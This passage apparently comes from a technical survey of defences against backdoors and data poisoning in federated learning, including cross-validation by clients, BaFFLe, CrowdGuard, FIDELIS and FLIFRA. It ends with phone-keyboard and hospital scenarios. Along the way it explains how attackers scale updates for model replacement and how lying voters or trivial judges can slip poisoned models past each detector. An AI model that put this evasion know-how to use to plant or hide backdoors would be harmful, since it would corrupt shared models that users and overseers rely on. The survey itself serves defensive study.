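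Signing data when it is created can help a little. A scanner could sign each image as it is taken, which would make later changes to the pixels detectable. This would expose a contractor who adds a trigger, but not one who mislabels a genuine scan. The contractor can sign the label too, but that only proves who wrote it. Text collected from users or web pages usually has no such signature.

A commitment also makes later audits possible. Hospitals in a federation could agree to have an independent radiologist visit, confirm that 50 scans chosen at random from 1,000 belong to the committed dataset, and then check them. If 20 of the 1,000 scans have wrong labels, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. The radiologist sees patients' data, but the server and the other hospitals do not. Such visits would be impossible for millions of phones, and a radiologist could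 still miss a trigger too faint to see.

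## Judging updates with clients' own data, and running both kinds of detection

A server that inspects updates usually has no data to test them on, but the clients do. Several methods therefore send models back to clients, which test them and report the results. These tests can reveal harm that isn't visible in the weights, but they let malicious clients influence the decision and may expose clients' updates to one another.

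### Cross-validation by clients

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, a different group from the one behind ProtegoFed, divide a round's updates into small groups and average each group into a sub-model. The server sends each sub-model to several clients that did not contribute to it. These evaluators test it on their own samples and report, for each class, only whether the sub-model classifies it correctly, because a liar could exaggerate a numerical score. If $r$ of the $e$ evaluators report a problem, and $r$ is at least 1, the server multiplies the sub-model's contribution by

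$$c = \max\left(0,\; v\left[1 - \frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right]\right)$$

where $v$ is 0.5. With three evaluators, one report halves the contribution and two remove it.

Grouping the updates makes model replacement harder. To take over an average of 50 updates, an attacker multiplies its own update by about 50. In a group of five, an update that large ruins the sub-model, and the evaluators notice. Multiplying by five would avoid this, but it gives the attacker only a tenth of the influence it needs in the full average.

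When one of ten sub-models carried a backdoor, halving its contribution cut the attack success rate to about 15%, but reducing its contribution to three quarters did not stop the attack. These figures measure the effect of a report after an evaluator has made it. Zhao and colleagues give no detection rate, and they leave out backdoors that need an added pattern, such as the yellow square.

Malicious evaluators can report a poisoned sub-model as clean or a clean one as poisoned. Suppose ten of 100 participants are malicious, the server forms groups of ten, and three participants evaluate each sub-model. The chance that all three evaluators of a sub-model with one poisoned update are malicious is only 0.07%. But about 30% of clean sub-models would have at least one malicious evaluator, who could halve that sub-model's contribution with a false report.

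Each sub-model averages only a few clients' updates, so the server adds noise to it before sending it to evaluators. On non-IID data, clients also have to tell the server which classes they hold so it can choose suitable evaluators. A hospital would have to disclose which diseases it treats.

### Voting on the global model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, have clients test only the new global model. The server therefore needs only the sum of the updates, and the method works with secure aggregation. It sends the new model to ten random clients, together with the last 21 models it accepted. For each class $y$, a client computes the change in error

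$$v_y = \mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}(y) - \mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(y)$$

once for samples of class $y$ that the model gets wrong, and once for other samples that it wrongly assigns to $y$. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers. The client compares them with the same numbers for earlier pairs of successive models, using the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. If the latest change is unusually isolated, the client votes to reject. When enough clients do so, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

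In the tests, a single attacker used model replacement to make a CIFAR-10 model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, or to make a FEMNIST model confuse two classes. None of the voters had samples with the backdoor feature. In the main tests, where rejection required five votes, the clients caught every attack and rejected 2% to 3% of clean rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. A server judging alone on a small dataset rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds on CIFAR-10. When the voters' history held only about half as many past models, they missed every attack on FEMNIST.

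An attacker who knows the method can keep the error rates normal on its own data, but not on data it has never seen. When the data was split between clients and server in three different ways, clients missed 11% of such attacks under one split and none under the other two.

The number of votes required to reject a model must be high enough that liars cannot block clean rounds and low enough that honest clients can stop poisoned ones. In the worst cases, only about five of ten honest voters noticed the adapted attacks, so with five votes required, a single liar could have let a poisoned model through. Andreina and colleagues estimate that a better-chosen number would tolerate three liars out of ten. The server must then require at least four votes, so four of the seven honest clients would have to notice the attack.

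Clients never see an individual update, but they can compute the total change in rounds they did not join by subtracting successive models in the history. The history takes about 200 megabytes for a 10-megabyte model, or perhaps 20 megabytes with compression.

The main drawback is that the verdict applies to the whole round. When a round is rejected, the server loses the honest updates along with the malicious one and does not learn which client was responsible. If 10% of clients are malicious and ten contribute to each round, about 65% of rounds include at least one attacker, who could get the round rejected by sending a conspicuous update.

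### Testing individual updates in trusted hardware

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) lets clients test every update inside trusted execution environments. The server's environment sends all the round's models to an environment on each client's machine. The client's environment runs the client's samples through the models and records the output of every layer. A backdoor must alter some of the earlier layers, even if it leaves the final answers to clean samples unchanged.

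For each layer, the program measures the angle and distance between a model's output and the global model's. It compares these with the same measurements for the client's own model, which it treats as clean, and condenses the results to one number per model. If statistical tests suggest that some models are poisoned, the program splits the models into two clusters, votes against the smaller one and repeats the process until the tests no longer suggest poisoning. Repeating the process can catch several different backdoors in one round.

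CrowdGuard detected every poisoned model and flagged no benign one in a wide range of tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including tests with non-IID data. Checking 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds on average.

A malicious client can still manipulate its vote by giving the program false samples. If 49 of 100 clients lie and the server takes a simple majority, one honest mistake can let a poisoned model through. The server therefore sorts the clients' ballots into two clusters, discards the smaller one and takes the majority of the rest. This should work if fewer than half of the clients are malicious and honest ballots are similar. An honest client with unusual data, such as a children's hospital, might have its ballot discarded, but the server would not necessarily reject its update.

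Clients learn nothing about each other's updates unless someone breaks the hardware's protection. But every client's machine receives everyone's update, so a single dishonest hospital might use an attack like TEE.fail on its own premises to read all the others' updates. Rieger and colleagues exclude hardware attacks from their threat model.

### Clients that train the judge

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the server with a blockchain, a ledger that the clients maintain together. Clients judge updates using a public dataset instead of private samples. Each client trains the initial model on this dataset several times and summarises the gradients' behaviour in each run as 45 numbers. It then trains an isolation forest on these summaries and proposes it as a "judge". All the clients test all the judges on a clean, held-out part of the public data and cast encrypted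 votes, and the judge with the most votes wins. In each training round, every client runs every update on the held-out data and passes the resulting 45 numbers to the winning judge. An update needs more than half of the votes to enter the average.

The encryption stops malicious clients from adjusting their votes to those of others, but the vote still could not distinguish a good judge from one that calls everything normal, which a malicious client could submit. Both would get full marks because the test only checks whether a judge calls clean data normal.

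The tests used pictures of cats and dogs, with 50 to 150 clients, a quarter of which flipped labels on 35% of their data. The judge usually caught 95% to 100% of malicious updates, but its F1 score was mostly 70% to 75%. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly 19% to 29% of honest clients. The global model still classified more than 98% of images correctly with up to 35% malicious clients, but the task was easy and training started from a pretrained model.

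FIDELIS is also the least private of these methods, since every client receives every other client's update and can try to reconstruct private data from it. With 150 clients, each round requires 22,500 checks. Carney and colleagues suggest using smaller groups of voters in future.

### A layer on each side

Instead of asking other clients to judge an update, a federation can screen samples on each client and check updates at the server. FLIFRA, which Anley, Genovese and colleagues, in *FLIFRA*, proposed in 2025 for networks of connected devices, is one such system. Each device removes the samples that an isolation forest finds most unusual and trains on the rest. (The paper's text says that the forest scores updates, but its algorithm scores samples.) The server then updates each client's reputation $R_i$ according to how far its update $U_i$ lies from the median update $U_m$:

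$$R_i \leftarrow \alpha R_i + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{\lVert U_i - U_m\rVert}{\max_j \lVert U_j - U_m\rVert}\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how slowly reputations change. The server excludes clients with low reputations and weights the others by reputation.

The table gives the F1 scores, in per cent, of intrusion detectors trained with 40% malicious clients.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Reputation only | Reputation and forest |
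|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2018 | 85.7 | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| BoT-IoT | 82.7 | 89.4 | 92.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.9 | 89.9 | 92.9 |

Reputation added 5.0 to 6.7 points and the forest another 2.6 to 3.5. Anley and colleagues did not test the forest alone, so it is unclear how much of its benefit depends on the server's layer. The paper also assumes that attackers control their devices completely, which makes the forest's gain hard to interpret because they could turn the forest off.

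WeiDetect, which tests updates on trusted validation data, outscored FLIFRA on UNSW-NB15 with 93.3% at the same level, though the difference is within the variation between runs. FLIFRA needed fewer training rounds than plain averaging, but each round took longer, so total training time on BoT-IoT rose from about 60 to 88 minutes.

Zhao and colleagues provide a clearer comparison by combining ProtegoFed, in which clients share centroids to screen their samples, with FreqFed, a filter that converts updates into frequencies, clusters them and keeps the main group. Honest clients unknowingly held 10% poisoned data, while malicious clients skipped the screening and uploaded backdoored updates. With 40% of clients malicious, the attack success rate was 40.3% with ProtegoFed alone and zero with both. FreqFed alone left it at about 98%, the same as no defence, because honest clients' updates also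 carried the backdoor. Each method therefore stopped poison that the other let through, at least for the one filter and kind of attack tested.

The two layers can also use the same kind of test. *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems* (Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko, 2020), a report for the EU-funded SHERPA project, proposes an outlier test for "local models (or data)" in a system that detects malicious software from records of which programs start which others. The test describes each client's model with 18 numbers that show how much of the client's activity consists of rare events. It then fits an ellipse around the values of benign models and treats anything outside it as suspect. With the best settings, the test caught all 4,500 poisoned models in a trial and flagged three of 500 benign ones.

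These experiments tested only local models. In this system, a local model is a table of counts, so it is close to the data. In a neural network, samples and updates are very different, and the ellipse would need separate features and training for each.

### Which detector suits which culprit

The table shows what each kind of detector can be expected to do. "Testing by other clients" covers cross-validation, BaFFLe and CrowdGuard.

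| Culprit | Update checks at the server | Metadata and attestation | Sample screening on the client | Testing by other clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client that alters its update | Good against crude changes, weaker against updates that resemble honest ones | Attestation may reveal modified software | No help, since the samples can be clean | Good if the damage shows on other clients' data |
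| Sybils | Can find similar updates if the same identities return | Can make false identities harder to create | No help, since the attacker controls the check | Weaker, because Sybils also vote |
| Poisoned data at a malicious client | Sometimes, but the updates may look consistent over time | Little help if the device and software are genuine | Works only if the client chooses to run it | Can work, but a rare trigger may leave no trace |
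| Poisoned data at an honest client | May exclude the victim and its good data | No help | Best option, if poison is a minority and looks different | Can warn the victim if the test covers individual updates |

### A keyboard model on millions of phones

Suppose 1,000 phones contribute to each round of training a 10-megabyte keyboard model. Because secure aggregation hides individual updates and phones rarely return, the server can neither score updates within a round nor track a phone's history across rounds. CrowdGuard would require each voter to download 1,000 models, or 10 gigabytes, which rules it out.

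A vote on the global model would add little download traffic. Ten voters with compressed histories would download about 200 megabytes in total, while the contributors already download 10 gigabytes to receive the model. Attestation would have to keep out emulated phones. If it held malicious clients to 0.1% of all clients, two or more of the ten voters would be malicious in only about one round in 22,000.

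The operator would also need to limit the norm of each update. Even if only 0.1% of clients were malicious, about 63% of rounds would include at least one, and without a limit, a single enormous update could get a whole round rejected. Zero-knowledge proofs can enforce the limit without revealing updates, though they may be too slow on phones for a model this large.

Under EU law, the operator can probably log IP addresses briefly to limit false clients, if it can show that this is necessary and proportionate. Testing a model on typed text is a further use of personal data even if the text stays on the phone, so the operator should tell users about it. Reporting which users typed suspicious phrases would be much harder to justify.

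### A diagnostic model shared by ten hospitals

When the clients are ten hospitals that take part in every round, almost every signal is available, including client histories. Metadata adds little beyond exposing a stolen account. Local screening is the natural first step because it requires few resources, but a hospital still needs a legal basis for using patients' records this way.

Reading individual updates is more sensitive. The Swedish authority thinks model weights might contain sensitive information, which suggests treating updates as health data. The GDPR protects health data more strictly than most personal data. CrowdGuard's hardware would be easier to justify than FIDELIS's design, which gives each hospital's update to the other nine and records it on a ledger designed to prevent deletion. If the time grows in proportion to the number of models, CrowdGuard's check would take each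 hospital about 15 seconds per round.

The hospitals could instead use BaFFLe and keep secure aggregation. A malicious hospital would take part in every round and might cause every round to fail, but the others could find it in at most ten extra rounds by leaving out one hospital at a time. They should train again for each extra round, because if they sent the same updates, the server could subtract the new total from the old one and recover the missing hospital's update.

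If a contractor poisons the scans at one honest hospital out of ten, the other nine are available for comparison. But if the same contractor labels and poisons scans for six of them, the poisoned hospitals are the majority, and a vote could favour poisoned updates. The hospitals can check for this risk before training by comparing their supplier lists, which requires no patient data.
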